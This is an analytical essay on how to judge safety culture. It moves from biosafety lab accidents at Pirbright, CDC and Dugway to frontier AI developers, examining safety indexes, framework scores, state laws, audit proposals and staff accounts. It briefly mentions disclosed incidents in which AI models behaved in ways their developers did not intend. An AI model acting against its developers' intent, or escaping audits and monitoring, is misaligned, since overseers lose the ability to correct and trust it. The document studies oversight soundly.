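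A whistleblower has also alleged that the two kept their access to BSL-4 laboratories after officials detained them at an airport. *NIH Watchdog Opens Laboratory Vetting Review* (2026), published by the small news site Bureaucracy Times, reports that the health department's inspector general has opened a review of how the laboratory vets staff. Neither a charge nor the opening of a review is a finding. Door records would show whether the two entered the suites, and the written access policy would show whether anyone should have stopped them. The failure would be procedural if there was no policy for staff under investigation, and cultural if managers routinely ignored an existing one.

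### Checking that a pathogen is dead

Missing or inadequate checks on inactivation contributed to the accidents in Beijing, at CDC and at Dugway, and probably to the one at Pirbright. Once staff declare a pathogen dead, they can take it out of containment and handle it with few precautions, so the test confirming that it is dead is the last barrier.

A method that a laboratory has proved on small samples may be unsafe for large ones. After the 2014 incident, CDC treated 50,000 anthrax spores with the same chemicals for 24 hours, and four grew afterwards. At that rate, about 800 out of 10 million spores would survive. Merial had this problem with its sludge.

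Testing a small part of a batch can easily miss the survivors. If a batch contains n live spores, evenly mixed, and the laboratory tests a fraction f of it:

chance of missing them all = (1 − f)^n

If a laboratory tests 5% of a batch that contains ten live spores, it has a 60% chance (0.95^10) of finding none and certifying the batch as dead. The batch would need to contain 59 live spores for the test to have a 95% chance of catching at least one. As the Army investigators pointed out, a laboratory can be certain only by testing the whole batch, which would leave nothing to use. Damaged spores also grow slowly, and the chemicals that CDC's scientist carried over onto the plates may have held back growth. Either effect could explain why the plates showed no growth after a day.

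These are procedural failures, because they can be fixed with a validated method, a longer test and a rule that covers every type of sample. But people in several unconnected organisations trusted a treatment without adequate proof that it worked, and a shared belief that guides how people handle danger when no rule applies is part of safety culture. If most of the profession held this belief, however, the failures do not show that the culture was worse in Beijing or Atlanta than elsewhere.

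The warning also spread slowly. In July 2014, CDC announced that its national inspection programme would emphasise proven inactivation methods. Ten months later, a customer discovered the live spores from Dugway.

### What people could have noticed beforehand

Each of the five better-documented cases had an earlier warning sign:

| Case | Sign before the event | Check that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|
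| Beijing | Two colleagues with a SARS-like illness about seven weeks earlier | Comparing sick leave with the pathogens in use |
| Pirbright | Letters about the drains from 2003 | Listing safety repairs still undone after a year |
| CDC | Live anthrax sent out by the same laboratory in 2006 | Asking whether the remedy covered every type of sample |
| Dugway | Mishaps that managers did not investigate | Following each mishap to its investigation; testing surfaces for spores |
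| USAMRIID | Trouble at the steam plant in May 2018 | Returning to watch whether staff followed procedures |

A staff survey would have missed most of these failures. People in Beijing and Atlanta thought they were handling dead material, so they could sincerely have agreed that they worked safely. At Pirbright, about 120 people had access to the institute's restricted area. If the safety officer had answered 1 out of 5 to "Managers fix safety problems promptly" and everyone else had answered 4, the average would have been 3.975. A better question would be "Have you reported a safety problem that is still there six months later?", with an assessor following up every yes. A survey would have had the best chance of working at Dugway, because technicians there would have known that nobody investigated mishaps. But those who had altered certificates would have had a strong motive to give favorable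 answers.

Inspectors did little better. According to the Army, laboratories prepared extensively for announced inspections and tended to cut back their work during them. Inspectors came to Dugway only every two or three years, and checked written procedures and cleanliness but not how staff produced the spores. A visit from someone who understood the science might have helped. In a 2016 report, the DoD Office of Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, recommended that all military laboratories with such pathogens set up their own scientific peer review. It closed the report's 13 recommendations in February 2019, but later decided that it should not have closed four of them and again called for a policy requiring peer review.

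Defra, the regulator at Pirbright, already knew about the problem with the drains because it had taken part in correspondence about them. Yet its inspection of the institute in December 2006 was satisfactory overall, and it then reduced the institute's safety reports from four a year to two. Defra also funded about 65% of the institute's work, so it might have had to pay for any expensive repairs it demanded. Bill Callaghan, who reviewed the regulations after the outbreak, told MPs that an independent regulator would have made sure that the drains worked. Defra officials denied that regulation was to blame. The Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills' *Sixth Report* agreed with Callaghan and called the regulator's failings an apparent contributory factor.

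### Hindsight and the charge of poor culture

Callaghan knew that the drains had probably caused an outbreak, so his claim may reflect hindsight bias, in which people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Investigators also look hard for faults only where there has been an accident, and "complacency" is vague enough to describe almost any laboratory, so a sceptic could argue that they would find a poor culture wherever they looked.

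Canadian inspectors found deficiencies at all but six of the Risk Group 3 facilities they visited, so finding deficiencies after an accident means very little. Repeat findings are more informative because US inspectors record few of them.

The value of a warning sign depends on how common it is in laboratories without accidents. Suppose 90% of laboratories that have an escape have an overdue safety repair. If 60% of other laboratories have one too, finding one multiplies the odds of an escape by only 1.5 (90 ÷ 60). If 10% do, it multiplies the odds by nine. None of the investigators published how common their warning signs were in other laboratories. The Army team visited two more military laboratories to learn about the science and organisation, but its published summary does not compare their safety habits with Dugway's.

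Records made before the event answer part of the objection. The letters about Pirbright's drains began four years before the outbreak, so nobody invented that concern afterwards. But investigators could still have picked out the letters that later looked prophetic. At least one other warning on file did not point to the likely source. In March 2007, the director told Defra that the institute's laboratories were old and urgently needed replacing, but HSE then found no defects in their main safety features, such as air filters, and the laboratory buildings were not the likely source of the outbreak. A fair test would be to list every safety concern in the files from 2003 to 2007 and see whether the drains stood out at the time. The drains had also probably leaked for months or years without infecting any animals, so neglecting them did not make an outbreak inevitable.

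Investigators do not always blame culture. The Pentagon's July review of Dugway blamed the protocols, and Spratt's group praised the staff at Pirbright. Inspectors criticised USAMRIID although no pathogen had escaped, so knowledge of a disaster could not have influenced their judgement. Inspections that lead to closure without an accident are valuable for this reason, and regulators should publish them in more detail.

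A blind comparison would be the best answer. Researchers could collect maintenance requests, incident logs, training records and inspection reports from a laboratory up to the day before its accident, and the same kinds of records from four similar laboratories that had no accident. Reviewers who did not know which was which would pick the laboratory they thought most likely to have an accident. A random guess would be right one time in five. If the test were repeated for five accidents, guessing would get at least three right about 6% of the time and at least four right less than 1% of the time. Laboratories would have to share sensitive files, and researchers would do better to use obscure accidents than famous ones like Pirbright, which reviewers might recognise.

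Until someone does this, an assessor reading an accident report can give the most weight to evidence recorded before the accident that shows a manager making a choice. The four years of letters at Pirbright meet this standard, but the suggestion that decades without an outbreak had made people complacent does not. The 2006 anthrax shipment shows that CDC had a warning, but not that its managers knew how narrow their remedy was. The altered certificates at Dugway are strong evidence about the staff who altered them, but to blame their managers too, an assessor would need dated proof that the managers knew.

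## How safety culture at frontier AI developers is judged today

No frontier AI developer appears to have published a survey of how its own staff think the company treats safety. There also seems to be no published study in which outsiders observed a developer's staff at work or interviewed a representative sample of them. People judging safety culture at these companies therefore have to use less direct evidence, mostly documents.

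| Method | Who judges | Evidence | Does it measure culture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index of company safety practices | Seven experts chosen by a non-profit | Public documents, news reports, companies' answers to a survey | Slightly; one of 37 indicators concerns reporting culture |
| Scoring of safety frameworks | Researchers at another non-profit | The text of the frameworks | No, only documents |
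| EU code and US state laws | Regulators and, in Illinois from 2028, auditors | Frameworks, incident reports, companies' accounts of themselves | Mostly compliance |
| Proposed independent audits | Outside experts | Internal records and staff interviews | They could, but this is still a proposal |
| Staff accounts in the press | Journalists and their readers | Interviews with employees | Yes, but only among people who talk to reporters |

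### The AI Safety Index

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. For the July 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators in six domains. They also sent the companies a 34-question survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese company Z.ai returned it, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Seven experts on AI and its governance graded the companies on the domains they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

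The reviewers graded from evidence sheets and did not visit the companies or question their staff. The institute cannot check most of what companies tell it, so it assumes official statements are true. It also says its method may undervalue "hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture".

The index covers culture mainly through an indicator called "Reporting Culture & Whistleblowing Track Record", one of four in the governance domain. Reviewers decide how much each indicator counts. If all domains and indicators had equal weight, this one would make up about 4% of a company's overall grade (a quarter of one of six domains). Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could decline to endorse the call and still have staff who take every danger seriously. The overall grade is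 therefore poor evidence about safety culture.

OpenAI's answer to one survey question about testing is better evidence of working habits than the grades are. The company said that outside experts had finished their safety tests only after staff across the company were already using the model. The reviewers reasonably criticised this, since a model can also do harm inside a company. But a company that left the question blank could not be criticised in the same way. An index that penalises frank answers can discourage them, just as a public count of incidents can discourage a laboratory from reporting.

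### Sixteen questions about whistleblowing

Nearly half of the institute's survey is about whistleblowing policies, the rules that protect staff who report wrongdoing or danger. OpenAI answered every question that applied to it, so its replies show what information the survey can collect.

| Question | OpenAI's answer in 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. Is there a policy covering staff who work on frontier AI, and can the public read it? | Yes, and it is public |
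| 2. Who is responsible for the system? | The board, the legal and compliance department, and human resources all have roles |
| 3. Can investigators start work without management's approval? | Yes, even on senior managers, and they can bring in outside experts |
| 4. Which concerns does the policy cover? | Breaches of the law or the safety framework, other credible safety concerns, and pressure to compromise on safety, but not misleading statements to outsiders |
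| 5. Does it protect people who report in good faith without being certain? | Yes |
| 6. Whom does it protect? | Current employees, contractors, research partners, suppliers and people who help a whistleblower, but not former employees |
| 7. Who can receive a report? | A board member, the chief compliance or risk officer, lawyers, human resources, an independent third party or a regulator |
| 8. What limits apply to former employees and contractors? | Some channels, such as a person's human resources contact, exist only for current employees |
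| 9. Can people report anonymously? | Yes, with technical protection, and the company promises confidentiality to those who give their names |
| 10. Does the policy protect people who go to outsiders? | Yes, fully |
| 11. If only in some circumstances, which? | Not applicable |
| 12. How do investigators get technical expertise? | They can consult the company's AI experts in confidence |
| 13. What deadlines apply? | Acknowledgement within 7 days and updates within 30 |
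| 14. Which forms of retaliation does it prohibit? | All retaliation; the policy mentions harassment, and OpenAI considers that the law already defines the rest |
| 15. Do contracts contain clauses that could deter people from raising safety concerns? | Yes, but they limit only public disclosure, not reports inside the company or to regulators |
| 16. What provisions does it have against retaliation? | Defined penalties for people who retaliate |

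Question 15 is about contracts, and the rest are about the policy and the people who run it. A company could answer all of them well even if no employee had ever dared to use the system. No question covers how many staff know about the policy, how many reports came in last year, or what happened to the people who made them. The companies are also describing themselves, as the biosafety officers did when they completed the European laboratory checklist.

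Multiple-choice answers can also make a company look better than it is. On question 10, OpenAI chose the option for full protection, and the question's examples of outsiders include journalists. But OpenAI's explanatory note mentions only government agencies, and its answer to question 15 acknowledges clauses that could limit public disclosure. The institute noticed the difference and gave OpenAI 5 out of 10 for protecting people who go to the media.

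The survey answers do reflect changes in written policy. In the Future of Life Institute's previous survey, published in December 2025, OpenAI reported no deadlines for handling reports. It revised its policy in January 2026 and now has the deadlines in the table. People who report concerns will benefit if the company meets these deadlines, so the next question is what share of reports staff acknowledged within seven days.

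The other four companies that returned the survey gave the institute less to compare:

- Anthropic pointed to its published policy on breaches of its safety framework. It has a broader internal whistleblowing policy too.
- Meta described a private policy and further protocols on AI risks that it was still developing.
- Google DeepMind replied that nothing had changed since the previous survey, in which it had offered Google's public code of conduct as its whistleblowing policy. The institute did not accept that as a public policy.
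- Z.ai also replied that nothing had changed, but it had declined to answer the whistleblowing questions the first time.

### Good policies and bad records

The Future of Life Institute separately scored each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 features. It took most of them from international standards for whistleblowing and added some about AI, such as whether the policy protects staff who report a breach of the safety framework. It then described what was publicly known about how each company had treated people who spoke up. The table shows both alongside the grade for the whole governance domain.

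| Company | Governance grade | Policy score | Record on speaking up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B | 5.7 | Renounced non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements in 2024; no retaliation case reported since mid-2025 |
| OpenAI | C | 5.4 | Safety-related resignations and disputes over non-disparagement clauses up to 2024; in January 2026, fired an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature, citing sexual discrimination |
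| Google DeepMind | C− | 5.6 | An engineer claims that Google dismissed him for protesting against its military work, which Google denies |
| Meta | D+ | 4.7 | Obtained a ruling that bars a former director from promoting her memoir, with a $50,000 penalty for each breach |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.5 | In 2021, dismissed an employee who had accused her manager of sexual assault |
| xAI | F | 1.0 | Staff leaked documents about a project that recorded employees' faces to train its model |
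| Mistral | F | 0.5 | No reported cases |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.0 | No reported cases |
| Z.ai | F | 0.0 | No reported cases |

A policy score of 0 may mean only that a company has published nothing, because the institute gives no points where it has no information. The differences among the top companies are too small to matter. The institute seems to average the features within each of five areas and then average the areas. Google scored 10 on all four features in the AI area, yet the table shows its average for that area as 9. If that average were 10, Google's total would be 5.8 and it would overtake Anthropic. If all 29 features counted equally, the three leading companies would score between 5.8 and 5.9.

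All nine companies scored lowest on checking whether their reporting systems work. The institute looked for outside certification and for statistics on outcomes, retaliation and the satisfaction of people who reported, and every company scored 0 on both. Only Meta scored any points in this area, for training its staff. These statistics would be much better evidence of culture than any policy, and the companies could publish them without revealing anything about their models.

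The index's record column comes closest to measuring culture because it describes what managers did. The reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. The mismatch was greatest at Meta, whose policy scored nearly as well as OpenAI's.

The record has its own weaknesses. Google employs far more people than Anthropic, so it would have more employment disputes even if the two cultures were identical. Some of the disputes also have nothing to do with AI safety. The index lists a Google sales employee's claim that the company punished her for reporting her manager's sexual misconduct, and notes that a judge dismissed it. An executive's dismissal could be retaliation or an ordinary disciplinary matter, and there is not enough public information to tell which.

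An absence of reported problems is even harder to interpret. The reviewers disagreed about DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some thought there was nothing to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation. As with the low reporting rate of Canada's private laboratories, a clean record could mean either good practice or unreported problems. According to the institute, a company with a good reporting culture has few leaks because it deals with problems internally. But a company might also have few leaks because its staff are afraid.

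The institute's description of best practice does include a direct measure: at least one anonymous survey in which 70% or more of staff agree that "I can raise safety concerns without fear". No such survey appears in any of the nine company entries. This is the right question, but a single company-wide percentage could hide the most important answers. Suppose a company has 1,000 staff, 50 of whom test models for dangerous abilities. If all 50 disagreed and everyone else agreed, the company would still pass with 95%. Hospital units differed widely on a similar question in the survey by Sexton and colleagues.

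### Scoring the text of safety frameworks

Researchers at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management, judge companies by what they have promised in writing. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic had the highest total (34%) and Cohere the lowest (8%), with a median of 18%. Three of the criteria concern culture: whether leaders commit to managing risk, whether the company has a strong risk culture, and whether staff can speak up.

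NVIDIA scored highest on risk culture in SaferAI's ratings, with 75%. Its framework describes "embedding risk-aware practices into the daily work of engineers, researchers and product managers". It also mentions regular safety drills and interviews with engineering teams about early signs of risk. On SaferAI's scale, 75% means that a company's implementation "appears thorough", but the researchers based the score only on the framework, so it would be the same whether or not NVIDIA had held any drills.

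Other scores rest on even less. xAI received 50% partly because it might survey employees about "important future developments in AI". Such a survey would collect forecasts but would not show whether employees are afraid to report problems. Anthropic also received 50%, for compulsory training in information security. Eight companies scored 10% or less, which could mean that their risk culture is weak or that they did not write about it.

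The researchers warn that they may underrate companies that do more than they publish and overrate companies that break their promises. xAI, for example, released its Grok 4 model without the usual document describing its tests, although it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results.

These scores can differ sharply from the Future of Life Institute's, depending on which documents the assessors read. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 75% on speaking up because its framework promises to protect whistleblowers. In the institute's December 2025 survey, however, xAI replied that its policy named none of seven listed forms of retaliation, from dismissal to legal action, and the institute later scored the policy 1.0 out of 10. OpenAI's scores follow the opposite pattern. SaferAI gave it 25% because its framework does not promise to refrain from retaliation, but did not count a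 separate OpenAI policy that prohibits it. None of these scores measures whether an engineer at either company would feel safe reporting a problem.

Even where the two organisations agree, they are not wholly independent, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to compile its own section on frameworks. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, and then gave it 90% for speaking up. The researchers disclose this and publish the reasoning behind every score for readers to check. But one researcher scored the governance criteria and two others reviewed the results, so there is no measure of how often independent scorers would agree.

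An assessor can learn more about culture from a framework when there are several versions to compare. xAI's draft framework included specific limits on dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's limits on cyberattack abilities, and in August it published a final framework without those limits. If managers removed the limits because the model had crossed them, that would be a clear cultural failure. But the limits may also have been badly chosen. Internal messages from those weeks could settle the question, much as the letters about the drains did at Pirbright.

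In February 2026, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause development even if competitors did not, and published its reasons at length. Stelling and colleagues cite this as a good example of how to explain a change. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers thought the change had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Both judgements can be right, because a company can be open about a decision that weakens its promises. The most useful evidence for assessing culture would be who inside the company argued against the change and how managers treated them.

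### The European code

Companies that sign the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models agree to promote a healthy risk culture, under Measure 8.3 of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Developers can follow the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, but they may choose other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission says the safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.

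The code gives examples of what this means. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, lists leaders who set the right tone, incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, enough independence for staff to assess risks without bias, and reporting channels that people use and managers respond to. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that staff should be able to challenge decisions internally. Another example is telling workers about the whistleblower policy every year, perhaps by publishing it.

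Some of these examples are much harder to fake than others. A company can prove that it told its workers about a policy with one email. To show that people use its reporting channels, it would need the number of reports and the response to each. To show that staff can challenge decisions, it could describe a release that managers postponed because someone objected, and the assessor could then ask that person what happened. Incentives are also easy to check, because the company's bonus and promotion criteria will show whether anyone gains by delaying a release. If European regulators asked for evidence of this kind, they would learn something about culture as well as paperwork.

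Outsiders may never see the results, because the code protects companies' confidential information. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules, including by requesting information, were due to begin on 2 August 2026. Meanwhile, published comparisons again rely on documents. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared an earlier draft of the code with what leading companies had already made public.

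*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns against treating safety culture as a solution that an organisation can install, because its elements are "not deployable artifacts with predictable risk-reduction effects". Culture determines which safety actions people regard as possible and legitimate, such as a junior pilot overriding a senior one. On this view, a company could adopt every example in the European code and still have engineers who would never dare to stop a release. This does not make the code's examples useless, but it is a reason to ask for cases in which staff acted on them.

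### State laws in America

Laws in California, Illinois and New York give large frontier developers duties that an assessor can check, but none of the provisions described here directly requires a company to measure its safety culture.

California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 protect whistleblowers in similar ways, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute. A developer may not retaliate against covered employees who tell the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the law. It must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. The summary includes no equivalent clause from New York's RAISE Act.

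The monthly updates could be useful for judging culture because they require companies to keep dated records of what they did about each concern. An assessor could trace a few concerns from report to remedy, as an auditor does with a laboratory's corrective actions. If no reports have come in, the assessor would have to find out whether staff have no concerns or don't trust the channel.

*New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reports that California, whose law took effect in January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. New York will give them 72 hours once its law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Like records of laboratory infections, these reports will probably cover only the events too serious to ignore. Close calls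 will stay private unless the company chooses to publish them.

Both states also require developers to publish a safety framework, and California can fine a company up to $1 million for violating its own. Stelling and colleagues point out that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. The threat of fines gives lawyers a reason to keep frameworks vague, while SaferAI gives higher scores to more specific frameworks. A company that weakens its wording after the law takes effect may therefore be more cautious about lawsuits but no less careful about safety.

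Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The audits could be informative about culture, but only if auditors look beyond whether staff followed the written steps. In the version of its framework that SaferAI scored, Anthropic had already promised third-party reviews, but these covered "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a review might confirm that staff completed a test report on time but miss that they had felt pressure to make the result look good.

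### What an audit of culture would need

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed a much deeper kind of audit, in which independent experts would use confidential information to verify a company's safety and security claims and compare its practices with relevant standards. They would examine the whole organisation as well as its models, because risk also depends on how people make decisions and how the company uses models internally. The paper treats safety culture, like governance, as slow to change. It suggests assessing it in depth from time to time, alongside extra reviews after a major release or incident and automatic monitoring of the models.

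Three kinds of access on their list matter most for culture:

- Governance records, such as the minutes of a meeting about a release, could show who objected and how managers answered, before anyone knew how the release would turn out.
- Figures on compute allocation, meaning how much computing power each team gets, could show what managers were prepared to pay for. An AI company that praises its safety team but gives it few computers may have the same problem as Pirbright, where the organisations put off paying for new drains.
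- Staff interviews could explain the records, if the auditors chose the people themselves and kept their answers confidential.

Companies would have reason to worry about leaks. The proposal includes safeguards, such as letting only some of the auditors read sensitive material, on the company's premises and under strict confidentiality agreements. It also suggests that AI could summarise material too sensitive to share. A summary may be good enough for a long technical log, but it is a poor substitute for an email or an interview, because it could leave out a casual remark that shows people regard a shortcut as normal.

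Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for how far readers can rely on an audit. At the lowest level, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them, and today's best audits reach about this level. Brundage and colleagues propose the second level, which gives auditors more access to confidential information, as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two levels are not yet feasible. At the highest, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

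Culture is also difficult to audit for reasons other than deception. Even an audit at the highest level could miss a habit that staff no longer notice, unless the auditors watched people work and knew what to look for. The proposal also does not set a passing score for culture, which even the nuclear industry lacks.

An auditor that is paid by the company it assesses and wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient, and a finding of poor culture is easier to soften than a failed technical test. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to work under standard contracts that stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They also call for research into other ways of paying auditors.

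### What staff tell reporters

Until such audits exist, much of the public evidence about attitudes inside the companies will come from employees who talk to journalists. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believed the companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted to stop training new models. Researchers and other employees feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several felt executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

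The belief that a model is dangerous is a judgement about the work, and someone could hold it in a very well-run company. The fear that executives will put profit first is a judgement about management's commitment to safety, which predicted later injuries in the review by Beus and colleagues. An assessor should therefore give that fear more weight as evidence of culture.

The companies' replies dealt mainly with policy. An OpenAI spokesperson pointed to new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson argued that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, said the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and mentioned that it had delayed training a recent model to allow more security work. A delay that costs money is better evidence of a company's priorities than a statement of values, but neither reply shows what share of employees trust their executives.

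The article cannot show this either. Mills does not give the number of sources at each company or the number who made each claim, and some of the debate involved people outside both companies. Even exact numbers would not help much, because nobody knows how likely an employee with a given opinion is to talk to a reporter. The same number of sources could come from a company with a few unhappy people or from one in crisis. Suppose the two companies together employ 10,000 people and 25 of them spoke to Axios. That could happen if 1% of the staff distrust their executives and a quarter of those talk (10,000 × 0.01 × 0.25), or if half of the staff distrust their executives and one in 200 of those talk (10,000 × 0.5 × 0.005).

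For similar reasons, an assessor should not compare companies by the number of insiders who speak to the press. Staff may talk because they are unhappy, or because they are not afraid of losing their jobs. Frequent complaints to outsiders may well be a bad sign, as they were at the nuclear plants. But the sources described open arguments inside the companies about whether to release or even train new models, and people who argue openly are probably not too afraid to disagree.

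Staff accounts are most useful when they point to something others can check. The disputes at OpenAI in 2024 involved clauses in employment agreements, including some that could cost departing staff their equity. The terms were on record, so readers did not have to rely on the former employees' word. The claim that executives are out of touch is much harder to verify, but an assessor could ask for every release decision of the past year that drew a safety objection, and trace what happened to the objection and to the person who raised it. To learn how many staff share the fear, an assessor would have to ask all of them, or a random sample, the same question and publish how many declined to answer.

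## Adapting the laboratory instruments to a frontier AI developer

Laboratory instruments based on asking people questions need few changes at an AI company. Those that count infections or inspect rooms are almost useless there. Most of the rest need rewriting because they refer to pathogens, gloves and waste, or assume that the person who takes a risk is the first to be harmed by it.

| Instrument | At an AI developer | Reason |
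|---|---|---|
| Questions about managers' priorities and speaking up | Carry over | Deadlines and fear of managers exist in any company |
| Tests of reliability and agreement within teams | Carry over | The arithmetic is the same for any questionnaire |
| Interviews, focus groups, tracing a concern through the files | Carry over | Staff need permission to discuss confidential work |
| ISO 35001's cycle of finding and fixing problems | Carries over | It does not prescribe equipment |
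| CDC's question about which lapses colleagues would report | Needs rewriting | The lapses are different |
| The International Working Group's 80 statements | Needs rewriting | Many name biological agents |
| Observation of work | Needs rewriting | Staff work on screens, so the observer has to attend meetings and read logs |
| Incident forms | Need rewriting | Companies have not agreed on what an incident is |
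| European and government checklists | Fail | They list the fittings of a laboratory |
| Infection counts | Fail | Nothing at an AI company corresponds to an infection |
| Correlating scores with accidents across organisations | Fails | There are too few companies |

A large developer is in one way easier to study than a high-containment laboratory, because it has more staff. A company with 2,000 employees can supply the few hundred respondents that factor analysis needs. It might also have the roughly 130 teams needed to test whether teams with lower scores have more incidents, since 130 teams of twelve come to 1,560 people.

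Comparing companies with one another is much harder. The Future of Life Institute graded nine, and a correlation across nine companies must be stronger than about 0.67 to be statistically significant. In other industries, the correlation between safety climate and accidents is about 0.4 at best. Staff also move between these companies and take their habits with them, so the nine are not really independent cases. An assessor should compare a company's teams with one another, and the company with itself a year earlier.

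### How an AI company differs from a laboratory

A doctor can confirm an infection, and a blood test can sometimes reveal one that nobody reported, but AI developers have no such event to count. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026 with six reports, describes how the company tracks and discloses misalignment, in which a model acts in ways its developers did not intend. Ten days later, *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating far more events. The two counts measure different things, so an assessor who asked how many incidents there had been could get either answer from honest people.

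In *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, acknowledged that the industry has no common framework with explicit disclosure standards. Chen blamed the incidents on security controls that were too weak to catch them and on models that improved faster than the company expected. Neither explanation shows whether staff had known that the controls were weak, which an assessor would need to find out before calling the failure cultural.

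AI companies have an advantage over laboratories, which cannot replay past pipetting. Computers keep records of what a model did, so a developer may be able to search old logs for an event that nobody noticed at the time. OpenAI described its six reports as covering behaviour observed in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to the previous October, about 11 months before publication. The company may have found it late. An incident form should therefore have separate spaces for when the event happened, when someone noticed it and when the company disclosed it.

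Laboratories also have more settled procedures than frontier AI developers. A microbiologist can look up how long to run an autoclave. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found no comparable scientific consensus for the most capable AI systems, and noted that most existing standards predate them. It divides the open problems into three kinds: those where experts have not agreed on what to do, those where common practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where everyone agrees on what to do but companies do it badly. An assessor can blame culture with some confidence only for the third kind. For the other two, the fairest standard is the company's own written plan. If a team planned 20 tests and ran 15, the assessor can ask why without first deciding whether 20 was the right number.

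AI developers also face less outside regulation than biology laboratories do. In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons*, the virologist Angela Rasmussen (2026) retells recent incidents at AI companies as if viruses had leaked from competing laboratories, and imagines the public asking why nobody regulates these people. She points out that virology is subject to institutional, local, federal and sometimes international rules. Her satire makes the gap look wider than it is, because California's law on frontier developers was already in force. She is also rather generous to her own field, since Pirbright held a government licence the whole time its drains were leaking.

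Many risks of AI fall on people outside the company. A technician who works without gloves endangers herself first, so she has a reason to wear them even if her employer doesn't care, whereas an engineer who shortens a safety test may endanger strangers and will go home unharmed. Asking AI staff whether they feel safe at work would therefore produce high scores that don't measure the risk to outsiders. Hospital surveys are a better model than factory surveys because they already cover dangers to patients.

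Staff at AI companies often hold shares in them, so a delayed release can reduce their savings. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company that grew out of the fear that AI could end humanity and is now worth $1 trillion on the stock market. An engineer there with $2 million in shares would lose $100,000 if bad news cut the price by 5%. Even if she isn't greedy, she may feel this pressure and not notice its effect on her judgement.

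Weak survey evidence suggests that equity keeps people quiet. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey by Movchan Agency, a marketing firm, in which 82% of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42% mentioned fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing equity. The question covered worries about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so staying quiet about an inflated sales figure would count. "AI workers" is also a much wider group than the staff of frontier developers. The result justifies asking about equity in a proper survey, but it can't be used to estimate how many people at any one company stay silent.

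Confidentiality agreements make interviews harder. OpenAI has acknowledged that some of its contracts limit public disclosure, though not reports to regulators. An outside assessor is neither the public nor a regulator, so a cautious employee might reasonably say nothing. The company being assessed should give every employee a signed letter that names the assessors and permits staff to tell them anything relevant, including about unreleased models. If the company refuses, the assessor should record the refusal as a finding.

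### Rewriting the statements

At an AI company, "safety" may mean preventing weapons development, stopping a chatbot from encouraging self-harm, or keeping hackers out. If staff have different meanings in mind, their answers cannot be averaged. Brundage and colleagues list four kinds of risk for auditors to cover: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, poor information security, and social harms such as addiction. The form could print these four at the top as its definition of safety. It could then ask how much priority the respondent's team gives each one, using the format of CDC's question about priorities with a "moderate" option added.

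The table adapts eight of the International Working Group's statements. The laboratory versions are paraphrased, apart from the first.

| Laboratory statement | Statement for an AI developer | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| "My organization cares more about biosafety than about the results of our work" | If a safety test and a release date conflict, the company moves the date. | Describes the choice that staff actually see |
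| Managers are approachable, communicate well and encourage reporting without fear of discipline | I could say that a model is not ready without harming my pay, my shares or my career here. | The original asks three things at once and omits equity |
| After an incident, people ask what went wrong, not who was wrong | When a safeguard fails, people ask why it failed before they ask who is to blame. | Little change needed |
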